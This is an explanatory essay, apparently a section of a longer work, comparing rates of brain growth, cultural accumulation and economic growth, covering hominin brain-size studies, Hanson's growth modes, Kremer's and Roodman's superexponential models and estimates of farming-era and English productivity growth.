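Hanson's growth mode for animals tracks the largest brain alive at any time. In his 1998 paper, Hanson took two trends from a 1983 study by Russell. Since the Cambrian explosion, the mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume, relative to body volume raised to the power 2/3, had doubled about every 50 million. Adding the doublings per million years gives the trend in brain size itself:

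1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 0.0295 ≈ 1/34

Hanson estimates that the size of the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. The 16 doublings since the Cambrian explosion made the largest brain about 65,000 times as big.

We can't tell from these figures whether growth accelerated, because Hanson used a single average rate for the whole period. The size of the largest brain also tends to rise as more species evolve, even if the typical animal's brain stays the same size. Hanson included the trend because he thought a human kind of economy couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

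According to Yudkowsky, animal brains achieved so little because what most animals learn dies with them. A crow may discover in an afternoon how to get at food that its species would need thousands of generations to exploit by instinct. But its chicks inherit only its genes, so they have to make the discovery again unless they happen to watch and copy it. A larger brain lets an animal learn more, but that learning is still lost when the animal dies. So although animal brains found solutions much faster than natural selection did, they did not accumulate them across generations.

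### How fast did human brains grow?

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Their brains do not fossilize, so researchers estimate brain size from the space inside the skull. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), which gives 405 milliliters for chimpanzees.

| Species | Average brain volume (ml) | Number of skulls |
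|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 | 15 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Brain size roughly tripled in 3 million years. At 25 years a generation, that is 120,000 generations, so the average growth per generation was

ln 3 / 120,000 ≈ 0.0000092, or about 0.0009%

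For a brain of 450 milliliters, this comes to four cubic millimeters. No hominin could have noticed such a trend, since brains in the modern sample range from 1,250 to 1,730 milliliters.

Measurements give nearly the same rate. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies and found that the logarithm of brain volume rose by 0.416 per million years, or about 0.001% per generation, which doubles brain volume in 1.7 million years. Hominin brains grew about twenty times as fast as Hanson's largest animal brains. This comparison is biased toward a high hominin rate, however, because rates measured over shorter intervals tend to be higher and because we single out this lineage for how much its brains grew.

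### Steady growth or jumps?

An average can hide jumps. The paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge held that hominin species hardly changed once they had appeared. *Through Time and Across Traits* explains that, in their view, average brain size rose because some of these species were more successful than others.

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested this with fossils from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago (94 of them, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*). They grouped the fossils into steps of 200,000 years and compared six models, including a steady trend, a random walk, no change, and a jump between two flat periods. The steady trend fitted best by far. They also calculated that 88% of the growth took place within lineages if the fossils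 belonged to few species, and 64% if they belonged to many. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used 285 skulls and also took body size into account. Experts disagree about the hominin family tree, the ages of the fossils and which species some of them belong to, so the team ran each model a thousand times, each time with a different plausible tree and dataset. The team found that brains grew relative to body size within species, and that the splitting of lineages had no detectable effect.

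Püschel and colleagues also found that brains grew faster in later species, as we would expect if brain growth reinforced itself through culture, language or social life. This is the most direct fossil evidence of acceleration, but it is not strong. Of their four main models, the one that tests for acceleration fits the data worst, perhaps because it does not let each species have its own rate. Later species also tend to have shorter fossil records, which can make their growth look faster. A different method also shows acceleration. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) finds that the human brain is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our size and ancestry, and that hominins reached this size through a series of accelerating shifts.

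Other researchers describe a much more uneven history. In Gingerich's account, brain size stayed nearly level until 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level again until 700,000 years ago and then rose until the end of the Ice Age. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a steep upturn when *Homo* appeared, about 2.5 million years ago. Tattersall and colleagues call the trend "extremely episodic and irregular". They point out that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, while *Homo naledi*, which lived only about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 500 milliliters.

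The two sides disagree less than it seems. A step of 200,000 years contains 8,000 generations, so a burst that lasted a thousand generations would disappear inside it. Du and colleagues themselves think that growth came in episodes too short for the fossils to show. They base this on a standard formula in which a trait grows each generation by

e × β

where e measures the heritable variation in the trait and β the strength of selection. With β = 1, a brain 1% larger brings 1% more surviving offspring. For a typical β of 0.28, Du and colleagues calculated that brains should grow by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. The growth they found within lineages was slower in all but one interval. Selection must therefore have been weak, or have come and gone.

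Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, make the contrast much sharper because they use an e of 0.009, which is 150 times as high. With that value, selection of typical strength would have tripled brain size in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years. No population could keep this up, since large brains have disadvantages and the useful variation would run out. But the actual growth needed very little selection. With the same e, tripling in 3 million years requires a β of only about 0.001, which means that a 1% larger brain would have to bring only one extra child per 100,000. They also calculated how much brain size would change by chance alone, and found that brains grew faster than that but not unusually fast for natural selection.

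Even in the account with the most uneven growth, brains grew slowly in calendar time. If all the growth in Gingerich's data happened during his two rising phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, brains still grew by only about 0.003% per generation.

### What limits the size of a brain?

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. A larger brain has to bring enough extra food or safety to make up for the energy it uses. Stone tools should have helped provide that energy by giving access to meat and marrow. Yet Tattersall and colleagues observe that the brains of the australopiths, the small-brained hominins who probably made the first such tools, did not grow as a result.

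Birth sets a second limit on brain size. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which also has to work for walking upright. Humans partly avoid this limit by growing most of the brain after birth, which leaves children helpless for a long time. Some biologists think pregnancy ends when the mother can no longer supply enough energy, before the size of the pelvis becomes a problem.

Human brains have recently become smaller. The modern average in the table is 11% below the Ice Age average, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) places the decrease within the last 10,000 years. Farming, writing and industry therefore all arrived while brains were shrinking or no longer growing.

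### How culture and brains could feed each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the acceleration was in culture. He claims that without inherited know-how, individual humans are not much more intelligent than apes. Skills such as cooking, hunting and toolmaking made it valuable to be good at learning from others, so natural selection favored larger brains and better learners. Better learners preserved and added more know-how, which made learning still more valuable.

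The loop is hard to start because a large brain is not worth its drawbacks until there is plenty to learn, which requires good learners to exist already. Henrich suggests that our ancestors overcame this problem when they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where they could watch more individuals. Lasting bonds between parents then gave children more relatives to learn from and more adults to feed them while their brains grew. Henrich considers this account speculative.

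The growth equation shows what such a loop would do. Let B be the ability to learn from others and C the stock of know-how. Suppose that selection improves B in proportion to how much there is to learn, and that know-how grows in proportion to both the learners' ability and what they already know:

dB/dt = p·C and dC/dt = q·B·C

Here p and q are constants. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dC/dB = (q/p)·B, so as B grows, C comes close to (q/2p)·B². Putting this into the first equation gives dB/dt ≈ (q/2)·B², which is superexponential growth with a = 2. But once limits on energy or birth stop B from rising, C grows only exponentially, because B is constant in dC/dt = q·B·C.

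In this sketch, brains and culture accelerate together until brains reach their limit, after which culture alone keeps growing, at a steady rate. Püschel and colleagues found faster brain growth in later species, which would fit the period of acceleration. Tattersall and colleagues object that brain size should have risen more smoothly if social life within the lineage had driven it, and they look instead for outside pressures that affected several lineages at once. Their objection counts against a simple loop between brains and culture, but not against one that stalled whenever a group lost its skills or its food supply.

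### When did culture begin to accumulate?

In 2024 the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these with tools made by apes and by people who had to work out toolmaking themselves. Hominin tools became clearly more complex than individuals could manage without accumulated knowledge only after about 600,000 years ago. This is close to the start of Gingerich's second period of brain growth, as Henrich's loop would predict. However, wooden tools, nets and knowledge of plants have mostly vanished, so culture may have begun to accumulate much earlier.

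The early population estimates are too sparse to settle the question. Hanson's series has about 10,000 people 2 million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, which means the population doubled about every 220,000 years. The next estimate is for 10,000 BC. The average doubling time for the whole foraging period is almost the same, at 230,000 years, so there is no sign of a lasting speedup after culture began to accumulate, though such averages can hide a temporary one.

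Culture also accumulated unevenly. *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016) describes long periods in which stone tools changed little, separated by short bursts of change, with smaller bursts within the quiet periods. Populations also sometimes lost much of their knowledge.

### Is culture faster than genes?

There are good reasons to expect culture to evolve faster than bodies. People can improve a tool on purpose instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance, and a good idea can spread within a generation. But traditions can also last for centuries. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while biologists can see the bodies of Darwin's finches change from one year to the next.

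Perreault tested the expectation in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) by comparing 573 rates of change in artifacts, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The artifact rates mostly cover shorter intervals, which would make a direct comparison unfair, so he fitted a line to each group on a graph of rate against interval and compared the two lines at the same interval.

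| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Culture comes out faster, by a factor of about 1.5 over one year and nearly 6 over a thousand. Perreault thinks these figures may be too low. Archaeologists often can't tell a very rapid change within one population from the arrival of a new people, so he may have missed the fastest cases.

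In his data, the amount of change over an interval of length t is roughly proportional to t^0.4 for artifacts and t^0.2 for animals. Steady compounding would give an exponent of 1, and accelerating change would give a higher one. The sizes of pots and arrowheads therefore show no sign of a self-amplifying process. But this is weak evidence about technology as a whole, because the thickness of a pot doesn't measure its quality, and measurements of spear points don't capture the replacement of spears by bows.

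### A debate before anyone had seen a mind

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) asks whether anyone could have predicted the rise of brains. Two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe without encountering intelligence argue about what the first talking hominids might do. The Believer expects brains to create complex designs about a thousand times as fast as natural selection. The Skeptic assumes they would be perhaps 50% faster, in which case they would overtake natural selection after another eight billion years.

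The Skeptic has the better evidence. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything like a cell, and the hominids' best product is a hand axe. Nothing suggests that vocal sounds will change this. The Skeptic also asks how brains could make anything complicated without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. The Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way, which could defend any prediction.

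The Believer has two good arguments. The first is that the first replicator had no precedent either, so a lack of precedent can't rule out another break. The second is that brains can use abstraction. Natural selection can evaluate a design only by trying it, while a brain that has tested a few designs can often infer something about many others. The Believer also predicts that improvements will accumulate in ideas rather than in brains, which matches how technology has grown since brains stopped growing.

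Yet even the Believer in the dialogue is far too cautious, predicting at most that brains a billion years in the future might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. Engineers already do this, and their brains are no larger than people's brains were in the Ice Age.

One commenter called the dialogue a brilliant parable about possibility that has no bearing on probability. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy and said that the debate would be over if it proved anything. He wanted readers to feel how absurd human intelligence would have seemed in advance, so that they would not dismiss a forecast just because it sounds absurd. The dialogue achieves that, but he chose the one case in which the Believer turned out to be right. The same observers could have had the same argument about the first eyes, wings or ant colonies. If ten innovations had looked equally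 promising and only one had transformed the planet, the Skeptic would have been right nine times out of ten.

Another commenter noticed that the Believer's timing also benefits from hindsight, since the dialogue takes place just as hominids begin to talk. A Believer who made the same prediction 300 million years earlier would have been wrong for a very long time.

### Why are chimpanzees so far behind?

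The Skeptic's best question is why only hominids should take off. In the dialogue, chimpanzees and hominids share 95% of their genome, and most of the evolution that produced one brain also produced the other. The Skeptic concludes that chimpanzees should be 95% as good at using ideas.

Yudkowsky's Believer suspects a threshold in ability. Perhaps learning in childhood compounds like interest, or slightly better abstraction makes the search for ideas much faster. Perhaps a mind needs some last component without which the rest is nearly useless. The Believer admits not knowing which is correct, and suggests that several may be true and that their effects multiply.

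Hanson sees no need for a special component. In his view, humans are primates with large brains, and culture accounts for the other differences. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements, with no clear difference in brain architecture. He says he would change his mind if there were evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design.

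A small difference in learning can have a huge effect once culture accumulates. Suppose that each generation retains a share r of what the last one knew and adds one discovery of its own. The stock S stops growing when S = r·S + 1, so in the long run

S = 1/(1 − r)

| Share retained | Discoveries known in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 94% | about 17 |
| 99% | 100 |

If hominids retain 99% of their knowledge and chimpanzees are 95% as good at retaining it, chimpanzees retain 94%. They end up with about a sixth as much knowledge, even though each chimpanzee learns almost as well as each hominid. Nobody has measured the retention rate, r, for any extinct species, and in reality discoveries also help people make new ones, which would widen the gap. But we can answer the Skeptic with this arithmetic, without assuming a new component in the brain. It also explains why knowledge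 may be able to start accumulating only once, as Cannell and the AI researcher Quintin Pope have argued.

Christiano gave another explanation in 2018. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, where skill in technology, science or culture brought little benefit. It is therefore unsurprising that fairly simple changes could make a chimpanzee far better at these skills, because evolution had not yet selected for those changes. Humans are ahead by much less at the tasks for which chimpanzees did evolve. When conditions changed and culture became useful, evolution began to select for it, starting with the easy improvements.

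Christiano's explanation and Hanson's can both be true, since selection may have begun to favor learning from others, and modest changes may then have been enough. Showing a threshold in the brain itself would require different evidence, such as a circuit or cell type that humans have and chimpanzees lack, together with a demonstration that technology depends on it. Brain size alone is not enough, because Neanderthals had larger brains on average than people today. The early tools also count against a sharp threshold, since hominins with brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's were making them more than two million years before culture clearly began to accumulate.

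## Were farming and industry fooms?

Human brains had stopped growing by the time farming began, but the human population has since multiplied about two thousandfold. Researchers describe this growth in two main ways. In Hanson's model, farming and industry were jumps from one steady growth mode to the next, so each is a separate candidate for a foom. In the rival model, people have always had ideas that helped feed more people, who then had more ideas. Farming and industry are then parts of a single acceleration that began long before either.

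### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from a history of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of the past, so De Long estimated it from population, using a relation between how fast a population grows and how much each person consumes. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onward and replaced the older ones with two newer population estimates. This gave him 54 data points for two million years. He then looked for a few exponentials that add up to the whole series:

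Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here Y is world output, and each term has its own initial size c and doubling time D. A slowly growing term can dominate for a very long time if it starts large, but a faster one eventually overtakes it. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best curve that rises to infinity, which reaches infinity in 2004.

Three of the four terms correspond to foraging, farming and modern industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, is the intermediate stage that began in 1730. Hanson found it hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a simple sum could not make the shift from farming to industry gradual enough, and without it the fit was visibly much worse. He therefore tried a formula that lets each transition be sharp or smooth:

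Y = (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. Economists call this a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. With ρ = 1 it is the simple sum. A larger ρ makes the switch sharper, and a ρ close to 0 makes it extremely slow. This version needs only three modes and fits slightly better with the same number of adjustable parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | ρ for the transition to it |
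|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

These figures imply a length for each transition. The growth rate goes from 10% to 90% of the way between the old rate and the new one while (y/x)^ρ grows 81-fold, which takes

T = ln 81 / (ρ × the difference between the two growth rates)

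The shift to farming took about 2,400 years, or about 1% of a hunting doubling time. The shift to industry took about 430 years, or nearly half of a farming doubling time. By this measure, farming was again the more abrupt of the two. Hanson thought this made sense because hunters and farmers compete for the same land and labor. Farming and industry help each other, since better farming frees workers for factories and factories supply better tools to farms.

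The third row of the table is harder to accept. If industry became dominant only in 2020, much of the twentieth-century economy outside farming must count as part of the old mode. The model also implies that world output in 2020 was growing at 5.5% a year, about half the new mode's rate, which would double it in less than 13 years. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Hanson wondered whether "industry" was the right name for the new growth mode. He looked for things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy sped up, and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. This suggested to him, "though only weakly", that the new mode depends on specialists who share knowledge across long distances. In *The Growth Groove Game* he also guessed that the farming mode arose because a better seed, unlike a better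 shoe that helps its wearer only a little, can open up new territory, and anyone who gets the seed gets the improvement with it.

### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson forecast the next transition by assuming it would resemble an earlier one. In the CES model, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 with farming and 144 with industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. The date is less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075. In one scenario, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

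Hanson called these results "fantastic" but thought that forecasts of farming or industry would once have seemed just as fantastic. He also checked what growth his models would have predicted in 1900 for the year 2000. The sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, gave only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the dates are less reliable than the growth rates. He also acknowledged that the economy might be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode is possible.

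Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, he had shortened this to days, writing in an abstract that the data "weakly suggests" such a growth mode.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked for a past test of his model. Many archaeologists had believed in a revolution in human behavior about 50,000 years ago. His model has no such revolution, and he predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. The two periods are similar in length when measured in doubling times of the preceding growth mode, at about 0.4 of a foraging doubling and 0.35 of a farming doubling. He saw support in stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and in a 20,000-year-old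 settlement in Jordan that resembled much later ones.

These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they provide little information about growth rates. A gradual speedup over 95,000 years fits poorly with the CES estimate of a sharp transition to farming. However, that estimate is inconclusive because the series has only a few data points from before 10,000 BC.

### A single accelerating curve

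The rival model goes back to 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a superexponential curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a firmer basis in economic theory and extended the data back a million years.

A simple version of Kremer's argument has three steps. First, every person has some chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it, so technology A grows faster when the population P is larger:

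(1/A)·dA/dt = g·P

Second, land is limited, so twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food. Output is A·P^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the shortage of land matters. Third, people have more surviving children when there is more food, so the population grows until output per person, A·P^(−α), is back at subsistence. If A rises by 1%, P must then rise by 1/α percent, which gives

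dP/dt = (g/α)·P²

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so the population doubles faster and faster. No single invention has to start the acceleration. In this model, farming and industry are unusually productive ideas, which become more likely as there are more people to have them.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and added chance. Roodman, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the model informally as

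growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where s sets the pace, B measures how much the size of the economy affects its growth rate, and δ allows for steady losses as knowledge and equipment decay. B is one less than the exponent a in the growth equation, so any B above 0 makes growth superexponential. Kremer's estimates of B for population were between 1 and 1.25. For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman preferred an estimate of 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half.

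The random shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman ran the model thousands of times, starting in 10,000 BC. In one run, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters.

In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman used a small example to show why technology causes the acceleration. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input that can grow increases by the amount of output. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The last row extends his example by one generation.

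| Generation | Output if technology stays the same | Output if technology grows as well |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

Output doubles every generation if technology stays the same, but grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold if technology improves. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of the rest of the economy. Roodman argues that steady growth appears in such models only because economists assume it. Hanson therefore also has to explain why growth stayed steady for hundreds of thousands of years and then jumped. He suggested that a faster growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that larger economies have more chances to find one.

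### Infinite output in 2047

When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity in nearly every simulation. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never reach infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Estimates that use a million years of data or a different selection of recent years put the median between 2041 and 2060.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter before then. Inventions take time to spread, which alone rules out infinite output, though not enormous growth. People also change their behavior when conditions change. The economy depends on natural resources too, and when he added resources that economic activity depletes to the model, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He concluded that the economy is unstable in the long run and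 could accelerate enormously, most plausibly through AI, or fail just as dramatically.

The model also fits the last two centuries less well than the period before them. Open Philanthropy reports that Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even when the model was fitted to data that included the earlier industrial growth. Since 1990, output has been unusually low. Three very high results followed by four low ones suggest that industry was more than a random fluctuation around a smooth curve.

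Without random shocks, a curve that is growing at rate r reaches infinity after 1/(B·r) years. If B is 0.55 and infinity is 28 years away, in 2047, the economy must already be growing by about 6.5% a year, but it grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Growth has been falling behind the curve for decades and would have to return to it before the economy could reach infinity in 2047.

### Can early data decide between the models?

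The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that the data before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. Many early population figures are guesses that may reflect researchers' assumptions about how populations grow. If so, fitting a growth model to these figures partly recovers those assumptions.

Whether population growth sped up or slowed down during the farming era depends on a guess about the population in AD 1. Common estimates put the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The population would then have doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterward, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 2,000 years, and growth slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, because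 a database that Roodman used to weight his observations gives a margin of 75% for that year.

The figures for foragers are even weaker. Roodman traced Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC to a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. The article's own assumptions imply almost 10 million, and when Roodman wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake. Roodman instead used older estimates of 125,000 people in 1 million BC, a million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. These imply a doubling time of about 233,000 years in the first interval and 158,000 in the second, so growth accelerates slightly, whereas Hanson has it steady. But the older estimates are also mostly guesswork. Some economists add that researchers often obtain such figures by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern foragers. The total then rises whenever people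 settle a new continent, even if their technology is no better.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the discussion that followed. He pointed out that a model with several exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits growth since 1500 badly, although the data for that period are the most reliable. He also argued that farming-era growth must have sped up at some point. If the population grew 5-fold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, far more than it grew. But this argument also depends on the figure for AD 1. Christiano acknowledged that if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that pace would give about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. He was inclined to accept Garfinkel's view of the data for those centuries.

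Garfinkel found jumps at least as plausible because the three kinds of economy seemed so different to him. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital, while farmers can clear land and keep draft animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. He also suspected that part of the growth after 1500 came from the one-time spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas. Christiano replied that a long list of differences is a poor argument for a jump unless something made them all change at once, because the result would look continuous if they changed at different times.

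Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is exactly 1 as in the simplest version of Kremer's model. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. But he thought this does little to answer the objection that infinite output is absurd, because output would also reach infinity in a finite time if a series of ever faster growth modes continued indefinitely.

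The poor data therefore make it hard to tell whether farming was a sudden break, but they matter less for whether growth accelerated overall. When Roodman shifted all the early figures up or down by the full margin of error, his median date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. The fall in doubling times from thousands of years to decades is also too large for any plausible error to explain.

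### Did farmers multiply faster than foragers?

Archaeologists can estimate how fast a population grew without knowing its size. Wood contains a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after the tree dies, so the amount left in charcoal gives the approximate age of a fire. If more people light more fires, the number of dated fires per century should rise with the population. The slope of the logarithm of that number against time then gives the growth rate, as long as the number of fires per person, which can be unknown, stayed about the same.

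In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015), Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used this method to compare early European farmers with foragers who lived in Wyoming and Colorado at the same time. The forager population grew by 0.041% a year, and the European farming population grew at a similar rate, according to Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015). Zahid, Robinson and Kelly also found that the long-term growth rate of human populations worldwide was about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years.

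At this rate, a population doubles every 1,700 years. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, notes that the American foragers kept up such growth between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, long enough for an 18-fold increase. Their growth rate was about 135 times the average for foragers in Hanson's model and half the rate for his farmers. If the estimate is right, rapid growth did not depend on farming.

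However, foragers can't have grown at this rate for long. At one doubling every 1,700 years, ten thousand people would become eight billion in about 33,000 years, and foraging lasted for some two million. Growth may have sped up for reasons other than farming, such as the warming climate at the end of the Ice Age or, in North America, the spread of foragers through a continent that people had settled fairly recently. Or forager populations may often have grown quickly and then crashed, so that their average growth over a very long period was close to zero. In that case, farmers may have differed from foragers mainly in losing less of their growth to crashes.

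The method has several weaknesses. Erosion and decay destroy more of the older charcoal, so fires seem to become more common over time even if the population stays the same. Researchers can correct for this, but they have to estimate how much has disappeared. Archaeologists also date some periods more thoroughly than others. The usual way of adding up the dates gives each phase of occupation the same weight, although a farming village generally had more people than a foragers' camp, so it can hide growth just when people turn to farming. Similarly, Christiano distrusted the method because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind.

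Other studies have found that farming did not lead to steady population growth. In several parts of Europe, the number of radiocarbon dates rises sharply after farming arrives and then falls again. This pattern does not match changes in climate. Skeletons offer an independent check, because a growing population has a larger share of young people in its cemeteries, but they are much scarcer than radiocarbon dates. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, used two large databases to study the question worldwide. They noted that researchers did not yet know whether early farming itself led to such declines or they depended on other conditions.

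A boom followed by a bust would reconcile much of this evidence. Farming lets the same land support many more people, so a population can grow very fast for a few centuries until it reaches the new limit. Averaged over thousands of years, its growth rate may then be no higher than that of foragers. On this view, farming caused a temporary burst of growth in each region without permanently raising the growth rate. Hanson's smooth farming mode would then be the sum of many local bursts at different times.

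### Why Yudkowsky thinks farming is a low standard

Yudkowsky had a different reason for saying that farming "sets too low a standard". Farmers had the same brains as foragers and improved their tools in much the same way. On his account, farming mattered because more food supported more people, who had more ideas, and because surplus food freed some people to work full time as smiths, priests or scribes. These specialists could develop skills that no forager had time to learn.

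In the growth equation, most of these effects increase x, the stock of people and knowledge, without changing the basic process. Specialization may also have raised k, the pace at which people turn existing knowledge into new knowledge. But even if output doubled every 860 years, a farming society needed almost 3,000 years to grow tenfold. Unlike the first replicator and the human brain, farming introduced no new kind of search, but it can still count as a self-amplifying rise under a looser definition.

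Farming was still one of the largest changes in history when measured by population. Kremer's model connects the two views because the extra people cause later innovation.

### When did English productivity start to grow?

Historians have much better evidence for industry than for farming, especially from England. Since the 1980s, economic historians have lowered their estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution, which means Britain must already have been richer before it began than previously thought. This casts doubt on an older view that economic growth started around 1800.

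Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much people produce with a given amount of labor, land and capital. In its simplest form, their method needs only wages and population. When more people work the same land, each additional worker produces less, so wages fall. They wrote this as

w = φ + a − α·l

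where w, l and a are the logarithms of real wages, the number of workers and productivity, φ is a constant, and α shows how strongly wages fall as the workforce grows. The Black Death provided a natural experiment for estimating α, because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to productivity. Once α is known, any change in wages that the number of workers can't explain must come from productivity.

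Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630, population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, the country could support more people at higher wages. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to about 1600 and estimate that productivity then rose by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

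At 2% per decade, productivity doubles in about 350 years, and at 5% it doubles in about 140. The Industrial Revolution thus made productivity grow two and a half times as fast, a clear acceleration but a much smaller one than the change in Hanson's doubling times. Output accelerated more than productivity did, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the falling importance of land once steam power spread. If they leave this out of the calculation, they find a much larger break in productivity around 1810.

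The exact rates remain uncertain. In the original version of Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), productivity grew by 4% per decade until 1810 and then accelerated rapidly. In 2023, they lowered the first rate to 3% and moved the start of the faster phase to around 1770. Their 2025 published version gives 2% for the first phase. In all three versions, growth began around 1600. Other methods give very different results. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity was no higher in the mid-1800s than in the 1400s, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

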